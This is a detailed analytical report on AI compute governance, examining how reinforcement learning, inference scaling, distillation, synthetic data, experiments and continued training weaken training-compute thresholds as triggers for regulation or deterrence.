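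Epoch AI also argued that longer answers are not a lasting burden, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general rate of decline at five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. These rates may be too high, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in general use.

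Falling costs weaken Ord's argument as it applies to companies. But they make matters worse for a state watching a rival, because reaching a given capability by long thinking takes fewer chips each year, and fewer chips are easier to overlook.

Epoch AI accepts that for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra thinking usually takes less compute than extra RL. It adds that RL enables tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of test-time compute, which a comparison of slopes on one mathematics test does not measure.

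### Controlled experiments

Researchers outside the largest projects have started to vary RL compute deliberately while holding other things fixed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the experiment that Epoch AI cited, mostly at Meta and with more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, kept 1,000 problems aside, and measured the share of correct answers on those every 100 steps. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

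R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of correct answers before RL, A is the ceiling that the share approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the share rises. With B equal to 1, a run that uses ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and one that uses a hundred times C_mid achieves 99%. Ord also assumes that his straight lines are the middle part of such a curve.

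Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000 closely. Their best recipe had a ceiling of about 61%, plus or minus two points across three repeat runs. Many choices changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers, larger batches and a stronger starting point also raised it. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

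The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* give that dependence a formula. The researchers pretrained small models on human games, applied RL on chess puzzles, and described the final score as follows:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the model's error in predicting moves at the end of pretraining, C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Models with lower pretraining error scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest RL budgets, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree exactly. The slope g also rose with the number of pretraining tokens, so a model with more pretraining started RL from a better position and gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical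 text. These models are tiny, and the formula covers only the stretch before scores level off.

Two other studies offer evidence on how general such laws are. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a power law to 63 RL runs on mathematics, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied two video-game environments and no language models. They could predict results at up to 100 times the compute of their small runs, but only after replacing the game score, which rises unevenly, with a ranking of agents against one another. Each tenfold increase in compute added 220 to 240 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, enough to win about four matches in five against the agent trained with less compute.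 They still consider RL scaling poorly understood and doubt that every environment has such a law.

Zhang and colleagues collected about 7,000 post-trained models from 2022 to 2026, estimated the pretraining compute of each one's base model, and estimated the score that only about 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 54% on MATH Level 5, 42% on the GPQA science test and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge. For four of the six tests, when they applied the scores estimated from one period's models to the next period's, the share of models exceeding them was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics the scores kept rising, mainly at high levels of compute. Results on the two kinds of test have diverged widely, with an estimate for 13-billion-parameter models of 94% on MATH Level 5 and 52% on MMLU-Pro.

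Better post-training has thus raised the performance achievable with a given amount of pretraining far more in mathematics than in broad knowledge. Pretraining compute also predicted the best attainable score more reliably than the raw base model's score, and larger base models often scored below smaller ones. Pretraining compute is therefore a better guide to a model lineage's potential than to its current model's capability.

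### Trading training compute for test-time compute

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied how far developers can reduce training compute by using more inference compute, or the reverse, in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. One technique is to pretrain a smaller model on more text than is most efficient for training, which increases training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. Another, repeated sampling, increases inference compute by having a model attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute. According to Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, saving one order of magnitude of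 training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

On a graph of training compute against inference compute, the combinations that reach the same score form an L-shaped curve. Near the corner, a developer can substitute one for the other. Along either arm, even a huge increase in one barely reduces the amount needed of the other.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord worries that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold. He thinks someone might first use such a large increase in inference compute on a few important tasks.

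A government could supply compute on that scale. A model with 11 billion active parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. A 1,000-token answer from it takes about 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Using 10,000 times as many tokens, or 10 million spread over many attempts, takes 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 chip at 10% of its peak speed would need about 40 minutes for that. A government with 1,000 such chips could do this for 10,000 hard problems in about six hours. Repeating that run about 450 times would use as much compute as the pretraining.

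The obstacle is the plateau beyond which more inference stops helping. Ord acknowledges that passing a plateau takes substantial research and engineering, but he points out that companies keep moving it. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Developers are also adding capacity for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks with tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Ord does not conclude that regulators should drop training thresholds, because models with more training compute can also think longer, and he expects the strongest systems to keep using a lot of both training and inference compute.

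### Ruiloba Portilla's measurements

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's worry against public data while a fellow with MIRI's technical governance team. He matched evaluation runs from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. His main comparisons use GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard general test), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by the total tokens the model wrote across the test and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for separate bands of training compute between 10²² and 10²⁷ FLOP.

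Scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened, and they also flattened within the separate bands. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. He therefore argues that a model's training compute limits how capable inference can make it, though he could not establish how the plateau's position depends on training compute.

He estimated an exchange rate between training and inference compute from the number of tokens that models in each training band needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models at about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models at about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He states that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. His token counts give a rate of about 1.2, because their ratio is 14.4, which has a base-10 logarithm of 1.16. A rate of 1.4 would mean 25 times as many tokens. His appendix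 cites the same chart as the source of the 1.4, so the number does not come from a separate calculation. Both values fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that he attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson.

The difference grows when someone extends the rate over the three orders of magnitude in Ord's example:

| Estimate | Orders of magnitude of inference per order of training saved | Extra inference for a 10²⁴ model to match a 10²⁷ one |
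|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, as reported by Ruiloba Portilla | 1 to 2 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times |
| Ord, from two older estimates | 1.5 | about 30,000 times |
| Ord, in his example | 1.3 | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | about 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 1.2 | about 3,000 times |

The last column is correct only if the rate stays constant over the whole distance. Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude, and Ruiloba Portilla's calculation covers one order of magnitude at one score on one test.

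The rate is lower still when measured in operations, because he counts tokens and a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. Under the most efficient pretraining recipe, parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so a model with ten times the training compute has about three times the parameters. If that holds for his models, generating 14.4 times as many tokens with the smaller model takes only about 4.6 times as many FLOP, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Substituting inference for training would then take less compute than either of his figures implies.

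Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured FLOP per question for 19 open models that each gave a single answer. Accuracy rose with compute and then levelled off, below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on easy tests and at higher compute on hard ones. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with 30 billion or more by reasoning for longer, while using less total compute. Some problems stayed unsolved however much compute a model used. Nearly all the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, because they kept writing when they could not find a solution.

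Comparisons across many companies' models are also weak because the models with the most training compute tend to be newer and to come from developers with better post-training, so some of their lead may have nothing to do with compute. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids most of this problem. OpenAI released both on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute (4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 5.5 × 10²³). It uses only about 1.4 times as much compute per token, with 5.1 billion active parameters against 3.6 billion.

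The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder tests, though this pattern didn't fully match Epoch AI's difficulty ratings. Each estimate of a model's gain comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the ratios are rough. They suggest that longer thinking can make up for a smaller model's lower training compute on easy tasks, but that on hard tasks the smaller model falls further behind as both models think longer.

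Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the runs by release date, in half-year periods. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, but the curve of scores against tokens flattened in every period. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. On most tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time, as Ord expected. Running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance became cheaper by a median factor of 73 a year. The factor was 32,000 with a different weighting and 27 without the group of models that included o1, so the cost clearly fell but the rate is uncertain.

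He says his main limitation is a lack of data. Once he divides the runs by training compute, token budget and date, too few remain to tell whether the exchange rate is changing or whether returns are diminishing more slowly than before. Training compute for most closed models is an estimate, with errors large enough to shift the rate. The tests also lean towards science and mathematics questions with answers that a program can check.

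### Many attempts at the same problem

Ruiloba Portilla did not test repeated sampling, which he lists as future work. All his plateaus come from ordinary test runs in which a model writes more or fewer tokens. Epoch AI similarly noted that Ord's slopes mostly leave out choosing the best of many attempts, and concluded that the returns to test-time compute may be higher than Ord estimated.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

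1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts to have a 63% chance, and one that never succeeds gains nothing from more attempts. Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to recognise the successful one. A program can run code against tests or check a formal proof, but a good military strategy is harder to pick out from a thousand candidates.

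*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines this kind of success rate with the standard scaling law for pretraining. It finds that a developer who knows in advance that it will sample many times should train a smaller model on much more text than the usual recipe prescribes. This still held after the researchers fine-tuned their models on example answers. Training compute depends on the product of model size and token count, so a smaller model trained on more tokens can use the same compute as a larger one trained on fewer. Two projects with identical FLOP counts can therefore differ in what they achieve with many attempts, even though both fall on the same side of any compute threshold.

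Ruiloba Portilla found that developers are already moving in that direction. Models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the most efficient size for their training compute. Smaller models cost less to run, which is reason enough to shrink them, so the trend does not show that anyone is preparing to evade a threshold.

The chess experiments suggest that success under repeated sampling depends more on pretraining than on RL. RL reliably raised a model's chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. But for the larger models, it left the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts almost unchanged, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised that chance more. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had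 almost never chosen before, but it also strengthened wrong moves. If language models behave the same way, a state that plans to sample thousands of times has reason to invest in pretraining, the phase that a training-run trigger counts.

### How far training compute still bounds capability

The training compute of a base model limits how capable later phases can make it, at least for a given generation of methods. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues and in the chess study, better base models performed better after RL. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. A state that sees a rival's pretraining pass a threshold therefore learns something about how capable the rival's model can become, including through RL the rival has not yet done.

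Training compute is a much weaker guide to when a rival will reach a given capability. DeepSeek's base model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and eight days of RL then raised its AIME score by about 60 points. A trigger at that level of compute would have gone off before the gain, and a trigger at 10²⁵ would never have gone off.

The evidence supports a margin of error of about one order of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on some tests, a non-reasoning model needs ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. His token counts suggest a similar gain from longer answers. Reasoning models improve mostly by writing more, so multiplying the two gains into a factor of 100 would count some of the gain twice. This suggests a threshold nearer 10²⁵ for a state that wants warning of what a 10²⁶ model can do on a single attempt. The threshold would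 also need to fall over time, because newer models reach the same scores with less training. The jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ in Ord's example is far larger than anyone has measured.

The margin could be wider or narrower for AI research done by AI systems, which is the work of most concern under MAIM. Research involves long, difficult tasks, and on harder tests the larger gpt-oss model gained more from each increase in tokens, which would make training compute a firmer limit than usual. But much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, where a program can check the result. A rival with a smaller model and plenty of ordinary chips could make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. The reliability of a training-compute trigger depends on which effect is larger, and measurements of single answers cannot settle that.

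## Compute spent on teachers, synthetic data and experiments

Pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and answering questions all run on the model itself, but computation that never uses its parameters can also change what it can do. The developer may have trained it to imitate a larger model, used another model to write part of its training text or grade its rollouts, and run hundreds of trials to choose a training recipe. A trigger that counts one pretraining run leaves all of this out, though it is debatable whether some of it should count.

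### Teachers and students

In distillation, a small model, the student, learns from a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the single token that comes next in the text. A student instead learns to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into a probability for every possible next token. After "the kettle is on the", the next word in the text is "stove", while the teacher might put 70% on "stove", 15% on "hob" and 5% on "counter". The student learns about all of these words at once, so each training operation can add more capability than in ordinary pretraining.

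The usual early example of distillation is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Both models are tiny by present standards, and the ratio may not hold for large ones. Leading developers now routinely distil large models into smaller ones, which answer faster and need fewer chips. In 2025 Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models.

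Making a distilled model takes compute to train the teacher, run it to produce logits, and train the student. Rules typically count only the student's training. But producing the logits requires a forward pass through the teacher for every training token. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, this takes about 20 FLOP per student parameter per token, compared with 6 for training the student. There is a good case for counting this compute, since it is used only to train the student.

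The teacher's own training is harder to account for. Adding all of it to the student's total would put even a phone-sized model over any threshold its teacher had crossed, which is absurd for a measure of capability. Leaving it out treats the student as if it had learned without a teacher. For a deterrent trigger, the answer depends on who trained the teacher. If the rival did, and the teacher's pretraining run crossed the threshold, that run already set off the trigger, whether or not the rival releases the teacher.

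There is no such warning when the teacher was trained in another country. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of a large distillation campaign against its Claude models, with more than 13 million exchanges. This is a looser form of distillation, because an outside customer gets Claude's text and not its logits. If, for illustration, each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens and the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, generating the text took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL. Counting it would add only 0.05% to a 10²⁵ total. The student's gains come from the teacher's training, which happened in the United States and so would not appear in any Chinese compute count.

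### Synthetic data, graders and environments

Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. Microsoft's phi-4 is the best-known model trained heavily on it. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data with GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pretraining compute. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case, yet it raises the total by only about a tenth of an order of magnitude.

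The share can go much higher when the developer throws most of the text away. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter of the writer, and training on it takes 6 per parameter of the learner, so:

generation ÷ training = P_w ÷ (3 × k × P_l)

The compute needed to generate synthetic text, relative to training on it, depends on the active parameters of the model that generates it and the model trained on it, and on the share of generated tokens the developer keeps. If the models are the same size and the developer keeps everything, generating the text takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the developer keeps one token in twenty, generation takes nearly seven times as much compute as training. Since the trained model depends directly on this text, it seems right to count the compute spent on discarded tokens too, as one would for RL rollouts. The EU's rules include synthetic data,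 but the 2023 US executive order did not.

Models also filter and improve text written by people, for example by discarding poor documents or expanding a basic maths problem into steps. If a grading model as large as the model being trained read the whole corpus once, it would add a third to training compute, while one a hundredth of that size would add almost nothing.

A program can score the rollouts for R1-Zero's RL tasks, but no program can judge an essay or a legal argument, so developers train separate reward models to score those. Training one may involve generating millions of responses as training data. The reward model then processes every rollout, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter and token. If it is as large as the model in training, compute per RL token rises from about 8 FLOP per parameter to 10, or to 12 if it also writes a critique as long as the rollout. OpenAI's researchers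 gave a "universal verifier" and reward models much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so this compute can matter a great deal. The compute for scoring rollouts belongs in the model's total on any sensible reading. It is less clear how to count the compute for training the reward model, because a developer may use the same one for several models and could count it once, in full for each model, or divided among them.

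The Chinese company Moonshot AI used models to generate entire training environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, the tasks and the rubrics for judging success. Writing an environment takes few tokens compared with the rollouts a model later produces in it, and a good environment can be reused for years. The FLOP used to generate environments is therefore a very poor measure of what they contribute.

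### A model that trains its successor

Synthetic data matters more for thresholds when a model generates it to train its successor. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains how this could happen through a technique called iterated distillation and amplification. The best demonstration of the technique is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind described in 2017.

AlphaGo Zero started with a network, M₀, that estimates from a board position which moves a skilled player would make and who will win. Two copies of M₀ played 25,000 games against each other, each using a search that tried out lines of play and ran M₀ thousands of times. M₀ plays much better with search than alone, which is the amplification. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the outcomes of the games. The resulting network, M₁, learned some of what the search had found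 and played better than M₀ when neither used search. M₁ with search was stronger still, and DeepMind trained M₂ on its games.

After 72 hours of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network's predictions could no longer get closer to the results of its own searches. With search, it had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the older version. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

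A version for language models would go like this:

1. Take a capable model and have it attempt many hard problems, reasoning at length and perhaps many times on each.
2. Keep the best answers, using a program to check them where one can.
3. Train a successor of similar size to give those answers directly, without the long reasoning.
4. Let the successor reason at length on harder problems, and repeat.

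Each round uses test-time compute to produce a better model that takes no more compute to run. Ord thinks a round could take much less time than the gap between large pretraining runs. He also says the approach may not work, because the gains may level off quickly, each successor may need more parameters than the last, or the engineering may take years. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a result as clear as winning or losing a game of Go.

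He expects the computation to reach the EU's threshold, but says that the threshold requires oversight only when a company deploys the model, so a company could improve its models a great deal in private. Ruiloba Portilla reads the argument more broadly, as a threat to thresholds themselves, since a better model of comparable scale would weaken the link between training compute and capability.

A worked example suggests that both can be right. If a model with 11 billion active parameters and about 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining attempts 10 million problems 20 times each, at 10,000 tokens an attempt, the attempts take 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. Training the successor on the best attempt at each problem takes another 0.7 × 10²², so one round uses about 5% as much compute as pretraining. A developer could run more than 170 rounds before the lineage's total reached 10²⁵ FLOP, even with every operation counted.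 With 1,000 attempts per problem, the total would reach 10²⁵ in the fifth round. In either case, the model would have reached a threshold of 10²⁴ before the first round. Repeated rounds therefore stay under a cumulative threshold mainly if the model starts well below it and improves with few attempts. It is much easier to stay under a threshold that counts only single runs.

The same data is less worrying if a developer uses it in a new, larger pretraining run, because the compute counted toward a trigger then keeps rising. Ord considers this the main effect of simple synthetic data, which would let pretraining grow again after developers run short of good text.

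There is little public evidence on whether anyone runs the full loop. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the trends he measured, towards smaller, longer-trained models and cheaper inference, create the preconditions for it by making long reasoning traces cheap to produce in bulk. But the same trends would also make sense for a company that only serves customers, and he says his data cannot show that anyone runs the loop.

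Models can only get so small, which affects how far the loop could go. De Vries puts the smallest workable size at about 30% of the most efficient size. Huang and colleagues found a size below which a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. A chain of successors that never grow would presumably reach a similar limit.

Anthropic published slightly more relevant figures in December 2026. Its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before any RL, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, though the two companies measure loss on different text. Capability can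 therefore rise without an improvement in pretraining. Ordinary RL is enough to explain this, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage.

### Experiments and unreleased models

Developers use most of their research compute for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research, failed jobs and models they decide not to ship, rather than for training the models they release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with all spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. Their definition of a final run includes both pretraining and post-training, so it covers more than a simple trigger that counts only the pretraining run.

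| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The denominators for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the two Chinese companies' prospectuses for their January 2026 stock market listings. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later. They used the hardware formula to convert each model's estimated FLOP into chip-hours, which they priced at $1.50 to $3 each. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn prices, utilisation and unknown FLOP counts, and used the spread of the results as their uncertainty.

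Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax's share comes from one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with 90% confidence. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%, and at the top of the range for Hailuo 02 it would approach half. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out work on hardware it owns, so its true share is probably a bit lower than 12.3%.

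The OpenAI figure is based on weaker evidence. Epoch AI took the spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI guessed that it was spread over two years and so put research at $2 billion. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated spending on final training runs, and Epoch AI estimated that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Using the low end of every input gives a cost of $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion, so the 9.6% could be off by a factor of two or more. The error would have to be much larger for final runs to make up most of the $5 billion.

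These are shares of dollars. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs' share of operations is higher than their share of dollars. Denain and Wu warn of this but don't quantify it. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP. They would reach half only if experiments ran at about a tenth of final-run utilisation. For MiniMax, they would reach half if experiments ran at a little under 30% of final-run utilisation. That is plausible, so the finding that final runs use less than half of compute is less secure for MiniMax.

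Experiments are hard to count toward a threshold because they leave no trace in any particular model's parameters, and dividing their compute among models would be guesswork. They also produce knowledge that other companies can use. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, since they can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders' publications, rumours or outputs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle much. If the prediction is right, a count of total R&D compute would underrate companies that are catching up.

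The opposing argument is about speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling R&D compute speeds up progress by about 37%, even if no single training run gets bigger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli attributes less than half to AI, after accounting for the extra compute the company would buy as its researchers became more productive, and argues that this is a reason to restrict R&D compute. The exponents are a modelling choice, but experiments very likely matter, given how much companies pay for them.

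R&D compute also includes compute used by AI systems doing AI research, the activity that *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* presents as the most worrying. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

### The choice of denominator

Whether a trigger misses "most" of the compute depends on what one divides by. The cases so far give very different answers:

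| Compute in the denominator | Case | Share outside the counted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and RL, in FLOP | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 0.2% |
| Pretraining and synthetic data, in FLOP | phi-4 | 20 to 25% |
| Base model and all further training, unit not stated | Composer 2.5 | about 85% |
| All R&D compute, in dollars | MiniMax | 77% |
| All R&D compute, in dollars | Z.ai | 88% |
| All R&D compute, in dollars | OpenAI, 2024 | 90% |
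| R&D and serving customers, in dollars | OpenAI, 2024 | 93% |

The first three rows count only pretraining. The last four count every final run of every released model, including post-training, so a trigger based on a single pretraining run would miss more compute than these rows show. The last row adds the $1.8 billion that OpenAI spent on inference in 2024, but excludes anything Microsoft spent running the same models for its own products. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs were still a tenth of R&D compute, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total.

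The right denominator depends on what is being judged. A finished model's capability is best judged against the compute that went into that model, and the omitted share of that compute ranges from negligible to overwhelming. R&D compute as a whole is more relevant to how fast a rival will produce the next model, and final runs are a small part of it even if all RL compute is disclosed. Total compute, including customers' chats, mostly measures how popular the product is.

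Total R&D compute is also growing faster than the compute used in individual training runs. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes RL, according to the LessWrong note *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there guesses that the very largest Claude models exceed it. On Denain and Wu's assumptions for pretraining, 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, and more if RL makes up much of it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on R&D. One such run would therefore account for less than 13% of six months' R&D compute spending, and probably nearer 5%, although Anthropic trained several models and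 also uses Google's chips, which may cost it less.

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that the whole project, including experiments, probably used more. OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute meanwhile rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. GPT-5 would not have triggered a government threshold set at the size of GPT-4.5's final run.

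## Training spread over months and sites

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead of starting with a bigger pretraining run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experimental compute than OpenAI could spare while Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming. A threshold based on one pretraining run assumes that a big gain in capability needs a new run, in one place, with a beginning and an end, and reinforcement learning (RL) weakens each part of that assumption.

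### One base model, several releases

Kourabi and Patel state that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains therefore came from post-training alone. OpenAI keeps the relationships between its models secret, so outsiders have to infer them.

AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5 came out, uses two clues to infer which earlier models OpenAI built on. A model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no information about events, depends on its pretraining text, and its price per token roughly tracks its size. These clues suggest that OpenAI used the name o3 for two different models. The one it announced in December 2024 probably came from GPT-4o, and the one it released in April 2025 probably came from GPT-4.1, which had a later cutoff. The method is fallible. The post also guessed that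 GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5 with reasoning training, but Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had used a smaller model.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. If that is exact, GPT-4.1, which came out two months after GPT-4.5, may have been GPT-4o with extra pretraining on newer text. Both accounts of o3 could then be right and differ only in what they call a new base model, since AI Futures Project counts a base model with extra pretraining as new. On either account, a trigger low enough to cover GPT-4o's pretraining would have applied to GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and then probably to no other model until GPT-5.5. OpenAI released o1, o3 and the first GPT-5 models between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

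### Where a run ends

A count that follows the model lineage avoids the argument about names. A lineage starts with a pretraining run from random parameters and includes every model that a developer makes by training a copy of those parameters further. GPT-4o with extra pretraining belongs to GPT-4o's lineage. A distilled student usually does not, because its own parameters start from scratch, however much it learned from its teacher. The compute behind a particular model m is then:

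C(m) = C_pre + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

C_pre is the compute used in the original pretraining, and C₁ to Cₙ are the compute used in each round of further training between the base model and m. Rounds on other branches do not count, since they never changed m's parameters. Suppose a developer pretrains with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then does three rounds of RL with 2 × 10²⁵ each. The third model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if each round continues from the last, but every model's total is 7 × 10²⁵ if each round starts again from the base. The developer uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP either way, and no single run exceeds 5 × 10²⁵.

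Pausing and restarting a run does not change its total compute. Long training jobs stop and restart anyway, and the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the state of the job, to resume from. When training the programming model described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor also saved partly finished rollouts and could swap in spare machines and new code without stopping. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL run by the company Prime Intellect that stopped while test scores were still rising and that the company planned to continue. A continuation would start from the saved parameters, so the total would be the same after a break of a day or a year. If a run were defined as one unbroken stretch of activity, the original run and its continuation would count as two smaller runs.

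Deciding when to total a model's training compute is harder if RL continues after release. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's updated R1 and notes that OpenAI changed GPT-4o many times under the same name. Among public examples, Cursor has gone furthest. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that turns users' reactions to the current model into rewards, trains on billions of tokens from their sessions, then tests and releases the updated model, as often as every five hours. In a test on live users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

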